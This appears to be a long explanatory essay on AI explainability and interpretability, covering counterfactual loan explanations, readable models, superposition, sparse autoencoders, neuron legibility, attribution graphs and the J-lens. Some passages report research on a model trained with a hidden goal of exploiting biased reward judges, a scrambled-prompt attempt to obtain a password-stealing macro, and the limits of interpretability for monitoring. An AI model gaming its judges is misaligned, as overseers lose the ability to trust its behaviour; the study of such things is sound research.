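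Lenders can give an applicant a *counterfactual explanation*, a nearby case that would have had a different result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would have got the loan with $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again at 34, with a different income and perhaps $15,000. The explanation was true, but it covered only a 32-year-old with her old income and exactly $14,000, so a complicated model may still refuse her.

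A faithful explanation can still be useless. "The model refused you because your score was below the threshold" is faithful but gives the applicant no information beyond the refusal. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) requires an explanation to carry some information about the model's behaviour beyond the prediction itself. Günther and colleagues report that, by this definition, attributions are informative only about models that are simple enough. They propose that lenders attach a card stating how far each explanation holds. An applicant without savings learns from their sample card that having 100 German marks or more would be enough, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the decision. This is much better than a bare attribution, but the model behind the card is a decision tree, a set of if-then questions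 that a person could probably have read without the card.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for high-stakes decisions developers should skip explanation tools and build a model that people can read. She argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original model could replace it. If the explanation matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

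This argument is convincing for explanations that stand in for a whole model, but less so for narrow ones. "This lender would have refused you if you hadn't had the job" leaves out nearly everything about the lender's model and can still be true. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals, for example that the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, but these limit how useful counterfactuals are without making them false.

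Like Peters, Rudin warns that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS doesn't seem to combine them in the straight-line way that ProPublica's formula assumed. Race could therefore have improved the formula's predictions by making up for its poor fit. Rudin argues that outsiders had to guess how COMPAS works because the company keeps the model secret, though she doesn't claim that it is fair.

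For comparison, she presents a model that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The three-rule model predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two models made similar proportions of each kind of error on the Florida data. The extra factors also make data-entry mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge who reads the three rules can see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

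The comparison is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about machine learning in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is secret rather than complicated. Rudin says that it would probably be readable if the company published it. The comparison also doesn't show that either model is accurate enough to help decide whether someone goes to prison. The three rules are open to objection too, since they treat young men differently from young women, but anyone can see that and argue about it.

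Critics of readable models usually object that they are less accurate. To explain the need for SHAP, Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best results on large datasets often come from models that even experts struggle to interpret. Researchers on the pneumonia project of the 1990s gave up real accuracy by choosing logistic regression over neural networks. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and the team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, a readable model did just as well.

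Rudin also gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. Nothing guarantees this for a particular task, and finding the readable model can take a lot of computing and expert knowledge. Still, a lender or hospital can try to build one and see. One of Rudin's proposals would require companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, which seems a reasonable minimum for credit scores and similar uses.

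Images are harder because no one can write a short rule about pixels. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. They use the comparisons to calculate the answer, rather than adding them afterwards as an explanation. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a user can see that it matched two heads without knowing which features it matched.

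### Language models built to be read

No one has a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Attribution tools work on text by giving each word a score, but Krishna and colleagues found that the tools disagreed more on short news items than on tables. A prompt can be thousands of words long, and every word of the reply would need its own set of scores. Rudin's advice is still useful when a company is considering a language model for a narrow job, such as scoring loan applications, because a readable formula may do that job equally well.

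OpenAI researchers have tried to make language models themselves easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code, keeping only the largest weights after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

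The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These parts were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that had opened it. The part responsible had nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another registered which kind they were, and a later step copied that information to the end of the text. The model could still do a task when the researchers froze everything outside the relevant part at its average activation, but it did much worse when they removed only that part.

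The researchers also used what they had found to predict a failure. A model that had to close nested lists worked out the nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They predicted that in a very long list the average would become too weak and the model would close too few brackets. The model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A saliency map could hardly have led anyone to that prediction.

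Interpreting these models is still slow. The researchers took about a day to work out each of the three mechanisms by hand, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

The drawback is far greater than for a credit score, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. They suggest building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and then looking for the same mechanisms in leading models. They have also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with a way to translate between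 the two sets of activations. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which made that model much more likely to choose the other mark.

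## Why can researchers not simply read the network?

Commercial language models are not sparse. To learn how one works, researchers have to start from the weights and activations that ordinary training produced, a kind of study they call mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can't tell from these numbers alone which ones belong together or what they represent, so they look for a unit of meaning, a part of the network that is small enough to describe and has one function.

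### A neuron for cats and cars

The neuron is the obvious unit to study when trying to read a network. In the late 2010s, researchers at OpenAI examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and found many that each responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. But one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who was among the researchers who studied InceptionV1, calls it the most famous *polysemantic* neuron, meaning one that seems to have several unrelated functions, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He also recalls that almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret.

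Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model on how well a person could explain them, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. That year, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace a decision. If the cat-and-car neuron is active and has a large positive weight to a later neuron, an analyst can't tell whether the later neuron is receiving evidence of a cat or a car.

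### Three features on two neurons

The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of the same neurons for each feature. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents something a person can name, and it can span several neurons.

An invented network shows how this could work. Its two neurons have to represent whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a boat. A cat sets their activations to (1, 0), a car to (−0.5, 0.87) and a boat to (−0.5, −0.87). Unlike the lender's neurons, these can have activations below zero. Drawn as arrows, the three pairs point 120 degrees apart. If a picture contains more than one of the three objects, their pairs add together.

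A later layer can check for a car by multiplying the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. When the picture shows only a car, this gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The same kind of check gives −0.5 for both a cat and a boat, although the picture contains neither. Researchers call these false readings *interference*.

| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat check | Car check | Boat check |
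|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer treats negative readings as zero, the interference disappears when a picture contains only one of the three. When a picture contains a cat and a car, both readings fall by half. When it contains all three, the activations cancel out, and the readings are the same as for a picture that contains none of them.

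The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, only about one picture in 3,400 contains more than one feature. That rises to one in two if each feature appears in half of all pictures. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks learned similar arrangements when features were rare.

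In a larger layer with 4,096 neurons, two randomly chosen directions typically interfere by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the example. Such a layer could hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference, as long as only a few are active at a time.

Superposition would make single neurons nearly useless to a reader. In the example, neuron 1 has the same activation for a car and a boat. The mixtures are also arbitrary. If all three arrows turn by 90 degrees, a cat becomes (0, 1), a car (−0.87, −0.5) and a boat (0.87, −0.5). Every check still gives the same result, but each neuron now responds to a different mixture. Cammarata compares a network in this state to a knot that could have folded in many almost equally good ways, so that the things a neuron groups together reveal almost nothing.

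### Unmixing the activations

If features are mixtures, researchers have to find out which mixtures a network uses. From about 2023, their main tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of parts.

Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point in the network. Each token, a word or piece of a word, yields one list of activations, x. The autoencoder has many more units than x has numbers. Unit i has a direction dᵢ, which is a list as long as x, and a strength fᵢ, which it computes from x as a weighted sum that can't fall below zero. The rebuilt activations are

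x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training leaves the model alone and adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here |x − x̂|² is the error in the rebuilt activations. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which applies to every unit in use, and λ sets how large it is. All directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making directions longer and strengths smaller.

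Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy each neuron separately, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons. In the example, rebuilding a car from copied neurons would take 0.5 of one unit and 0.87 of another, for a penalty of 1.37λ. A unit that points in the car's direction can do it with a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. The same is true of the boat, so training favours units that match the three features. Researchers then look at the text on which each unit is strongest and name the unit, often with a language model's help.

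The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the picture shows only a cat. At the correct strength of 1, the error is zero and the penalty is 0.2. At a strength of 0.9, the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, which gives a lower total of 0.19, so the autoencoder will underestimate the cat by 10 per cent. Later designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest units instead of penalising strength.

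A more serious side effect is that the autoencoder can produce features that the network does not use. If cats and cars often appear together, a spare unit pointing at (0.5, 0.87) can rebuild both with a strength of 1, while separate cat and car units need a total strength of 2. Training will then favour a "cat and car" unit, even if no later part of the network uses that combination as a single feature. The autoencoder finds a short description of the activations, which may not match how the network divides them up. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, add that autoencoders can produce plausible features even for networks with random weights.

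For a time, researchers seemed able to make progress by training larger autoencoders. In 2024, Anthropic used autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei estimated in 2025 that even a small model might contain a billion or more features, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent. The number they found also depended partly on how many units they chose to give the autoencoders before training.

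Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by putting x̂ in place of x and letting the rest of the model run. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and following a chain of features through the network takes several. Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field didn't realise how large the damage was because papers reported it on a misleading scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the same improvement takes more computing when the loss is already low.

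Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though it is difficult to convert loss into an amount of computing, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems.

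### Were the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Another well-known example from InceptionV1 was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah found it together in 2019 and assumed that later neurons could recover the car feature from the combination. Cammarata says none of them do, and he knows of no other published example.

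Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The size of the network and the training data hadn't changed, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original last layer was so hard to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

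This is good evidence about InceptionV1, even though "easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement. But InceptionV1 only sorts pictures into about a thousand classes. A language model has to represent far more things, so it is more likely to run short of neurons.

Cammarata has done a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The figures depend on the cutoff below which he ignores weak activations and on what he counts as one job.

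Cammarata's example shows how flexible "one job" can be. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but Cammarata, who watched such neurons develop during training, sees one job with offshoots. If most neurons develop this way, the things each one responds to are related, and an analyst who knows one can often guess the rest, whereas under superposition the grouping would be arbitrary. However, people can find some link between almost any two things after the fact, so an explanation such as the V shape should predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs.

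Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such predictions on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write a short description of a neuron, gave it to a second model and set that model three tasks:

- *Detection*: it judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and could tell such passages from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
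- *Simulation*: it estimated the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put in these estimates, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
- *Writing*: it wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The writing task is especially convincing, because a description that only summarised past examples would be unlikely to beat all of them. Detection is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 100, and the judge misses 5 per cent of those passages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases but also wrongly flag 495 others.

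The descriptions also mainly cover strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent. To show that weaker ones matter less, Tigges and colleagues set them to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 with the strongest activations for each token, about 7.8 per cent, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

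The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is modest but not negligible. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that doubling the computing used in training lowers a language model's loss by about 3.4 per cent, so the rise cancels most of the gain from one doubling. Bushnaq estimated that a single autoencoder in 2024 cancelled the gain from more than three doublings. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it supports starting with neurons when trying to read a network.

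Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that even these may be readable if researchers look at what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatically written description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention that name.

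The reason is how a neuron is connected. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains that a neuron multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total shared by all the layers. Many different inputs can activate the neuron, but its contribution always points in one direction or its opposite. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

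The share of neurons that respond to unrelated things may be higher than this 1 per cent, because the John neuron responds to unrelated things and still passes the test. Since it passes, an analyst who sees it fire knows what it adds to the answer, but has to look at earlier neurons to find out why it fired.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact wasn't stored in any one of them. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a model, though they would have to read many neurons to account for one fact.

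### How many neurons someone would have to read

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 320 neurons comes from one model and covers only the experts that the router chose. Each layer also has a shared expert that is always on, which they left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. If the shared expert's neurons are selected from the same pool as all the others, keeping 12 per cent is enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

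inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open-weight models needed to stay within the same limit. The *share* fell as models grew, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the *number* it needed for each token was about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every token:

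| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai counted neurons without trying to describe them, so this doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are legible. But if each of the 286,000 neurons had a ten-word description, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 190 hours to finish the descriptions for one token. Software could read them instead, but people would then have to trust its summary.

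inneratom-ai also doubts that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so it may seem to specialise because the router has already sorted its input. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is.

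### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

Cammarata's essay drew excited reactions and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change overall. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings. These comments date from October. In November, Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published experiments that partly answer Potts's complaint that the idea is a hunch, but not his doubt that legible neurons make the hard problems easier.

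Hilton's figure of 0.01 per cent is hard to assess because *Media Monitor* does not specify what it measures. It could be the share of neurons that have an accurate description, or the share of behaviours that someone can explain from start to finish. It could also refer to predictive ability, in which case it might mean that the parts people can explain would predict text only as well as a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing.

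Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, depending on the measure. Suppose researchers have accurate descriptions of 90 per cent of a model's neurons, and that explaining a certain behaviour requires descriptions of 88 neurons. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that all 88 have accurate descriptions is 0.9^88, or just under 0.01 per cent. Real gaps may not fall at random, and an explanation may still work without a few of the neurons, but researchers could describe most of a model's neurons accurately and still be able to explain very few of its behaviours.

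Even complete descriptions of the individual neurons wouldn't explain the whole model, because its behaviour also depends on how the neurons combine. Suppose one lender approves applicants who have both low debt and a steady job, and another approves applicants who have either. Each could use a network with one neuron that outputs 1 for low debt and another that outputs 1 for a steady job. A final neuron adds the two outputs and approves the loan if the sum is above a threshold, which is 1.5 at the first lender and 0.5 at the second. The first two neurons are easy to interpret and identical in both networks, but only the second lender would approve an applicant with low debt and no steady job.

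An analyst can look up the threshold when there are only two neurons, but 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs that might affect each other, as well as larger combinations. Descriptions of neurons also leave out attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. Cammarata accepts that what he announced is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Researchers have begun to trace some combinations through working models, but only for particular answers.

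Average loss is also a poor test of whether a description covers the behaviour that people worry about. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and setting its weak activations to zero makes its predictions there much worse, adding 10 to the loss on that token. This would raise the average loss by only 0.00001. For a model with an average loss of 2, that is 0.0005 per cent, too small to notice next to 2.9 per cent. Weak activations could therefore matter in the dangerous case even if removing them barely changes the average loss.

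testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original reasons for studying networks this way was to anticipate problematic behaviour before anyone had seen it, including in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions based on ordinary text are least secure in just those situations. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the new methods work on their private models, whose architectures are secret.

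## How much of a working language model can be read today?

Anthropic's researchers have used two main methods to read the company's commercial models. One traces the steps that led to a single answer, and the other turns the activations in the middle of a network into a list of words.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence in training, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Both would produce the same answer, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a method called circuit tracing to find out which happened.

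*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works. The researchers build a *replacement model*, a copy of the language model with features in place of its layers of neurons. They chose features because single neurons seemed too mixed to read, a view that Cammarata now disputes. The features come from a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace that layer. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For Haiku, the researchers trained 30 million features, with a sparsity penalty that left only about 235 active on an average token.

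The copy is imperfect. For Haiku, the transcoder's average error in rebuilding the neurons' output was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original had predicted with high confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing error back at every layer and fix the copy's attention at the values it had in the original. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

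The researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of what contributed to what. Its points are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the activation of the first feature multiplied by its weight to the second. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 1.5. If features for "capital" contribute another 1 and an error contributes 0.5, the total is 3, of which the researchers can account for 2.5.

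Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of points to a tenth but loses 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of points can still remain, so people group features with similar meanings by hand.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin. The model therefore reached the answer both in two steps and by a shortcut.

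The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features barely changed. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Texas was a real step on the way to the answer.

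A graph can also help to distinguish between two explanations of the same answer, such as a hidden goal and a habit. The version of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting biased judges had learned, among other things, that the judges liked chocolate in recipes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, ordinary recipe features contributed most to this answer, as if chocolate had become a habit, and the features for the judges' biases contributed only weakly. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the model answered "vegetables". A weak contribution can evidently still decide an answer, so researchers need interventions as well as the graph to explain it.

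### Three prompts in four

By their own estimate, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from their graphs into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their graphs are far from complete.

Attention causes many of the failures. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues use the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because of a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". This is true but useless, because it doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945. The researchers later found features that seem to mark the correct option, and confirmed by intervention that these matter, but they could only guess at how the whole mechanism works.

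Errors can also hide the important part of a computation. When a user asked for a password-stealing macro with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused. Almost all the points on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had learned from more ordinary text. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

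The graphs normally include only active features, but a feature can matter because it is inactive. By default, Haiku responds that it can't answer a question about a person, and features for familiar names switch this default off. If the model invents facts about someone it has little information on, this may be because the "can't answer" features were inactive. To discover this, the researchers had to compare prompts about a famous name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Without a suspicion to follow, they would have had tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

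The graphs are also less reliable across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in both the corrected copy and the original model and compared the effects. These were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A claim that one feature activates another in a nearby layer is therefore safer than an explanation that spans the whole network.

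Reading these graphs is also slow. A trained researcher usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, and checking it takes longer. Each graph explains one token, so reading one for every token of a 500-token reply would take 500 to 1,000 hours, even if every graph were informative. Most words in a reply are of no interest, but somebody has to decide which ones matter. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that extending this work to the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

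### Turning activations into words

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a method that needs much less compute.

A language model's last step converts its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers have long tried applying this step to activations from earlier layers, but the results become unreadable further from the end because earlier layers represent things in a different form. The J-lens translates the earlier activations into the final layer's form before applying the last step.

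A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry is the amount by which a tiny increase in one number, here an activation in a middle layer, would change another number, here a final activation. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these tables for the current token and all later ones, then average them over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is one table, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

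token scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm is a rescaling and W is the model's own last step. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

The researchers take an average because they want to know what the model is disposed to mention in general, rather than what it will do with the information in one prompt. Suppose a pattern of activations raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of four contexts. It also raises "eight" by 1 in a question about legs, "silk" by 1 in a question about thread, "venom" by 1 in a question about poison, and "web" by 1 in a question about homes. In each context, the specific answer rises more than "spider". Averaged over all four, though, each answer rises by only 0.25 and "spider" by 0.5, so the lens labels the pattern "spider".

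Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. They also told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

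### Swapping the spider for an ant

These readings could only reflect work the model does elsewhere. To test this, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with an equal amount of the pattern for "ant" and left everything else alone. The model then answered "6". On 50 prompts that needed one unspoken step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

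Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. The model evidently used the animal, the unspoken step, before it had the answer. This counts against the possibility that the pattern for "spider" overlaps with the pattern for "eight" and that swapping the animals just inserts a different answer. In that case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

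Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the activations that they can build from a small number of J-lens patterns, usually up to 25. They wanted to know whether a concept's effect on reasoning depends on this part of the activations or on the rest. They therefore found each unspoken step a second way, without the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China without naming it, and subtracted the average for all the steps in the experiment. They then split the resulting pattern in two. The part inside the J-space typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of it, measured by variance, but had most of the effect:

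| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The J-lens patterns themselves | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the outside part works largely by changing the J-space later in the network.

This is the best evidence so far that researchers can read some of a commercial model's silent reasoning, although the swaps often fail. In a broader test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in 16 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital or language is. Of 192 swaps, 76 gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them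 in a way that doesn't match the lens's patterns.

If someone asks why the model answered "Austin", the lens would probably list "Texas" in the middle layers, and a swap could show whether "Texas" affected the answer. The lens cannot show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, or that a shortcut also contributed. An attribution graph can show both, but it works for only a quarter of prompts.

### Under ten per cent

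The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. It is readable only from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones just predict the next token. About 25 J-lens patterns are active at a time. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure may be too high as a count of ideas, since several words can describe one thing. When Sonnet read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at once.

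The researchers tested whether this small share of the variation matters by removing the ten strongest J-lens patterns at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. With the heaviest removal, Sonnet's accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. It still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text instead of the J-space.

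A word in the J-space can affect a model's output on one task and not on another. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A researcher who wanted to know why the model was writing in Spanish would have found "Spanish" in the J-space before the swap and wrongly concluded that it was the cause.

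Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass the J-space, as writing Spanish does. They can't yet predict which tasks depend on the J-space, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter it.

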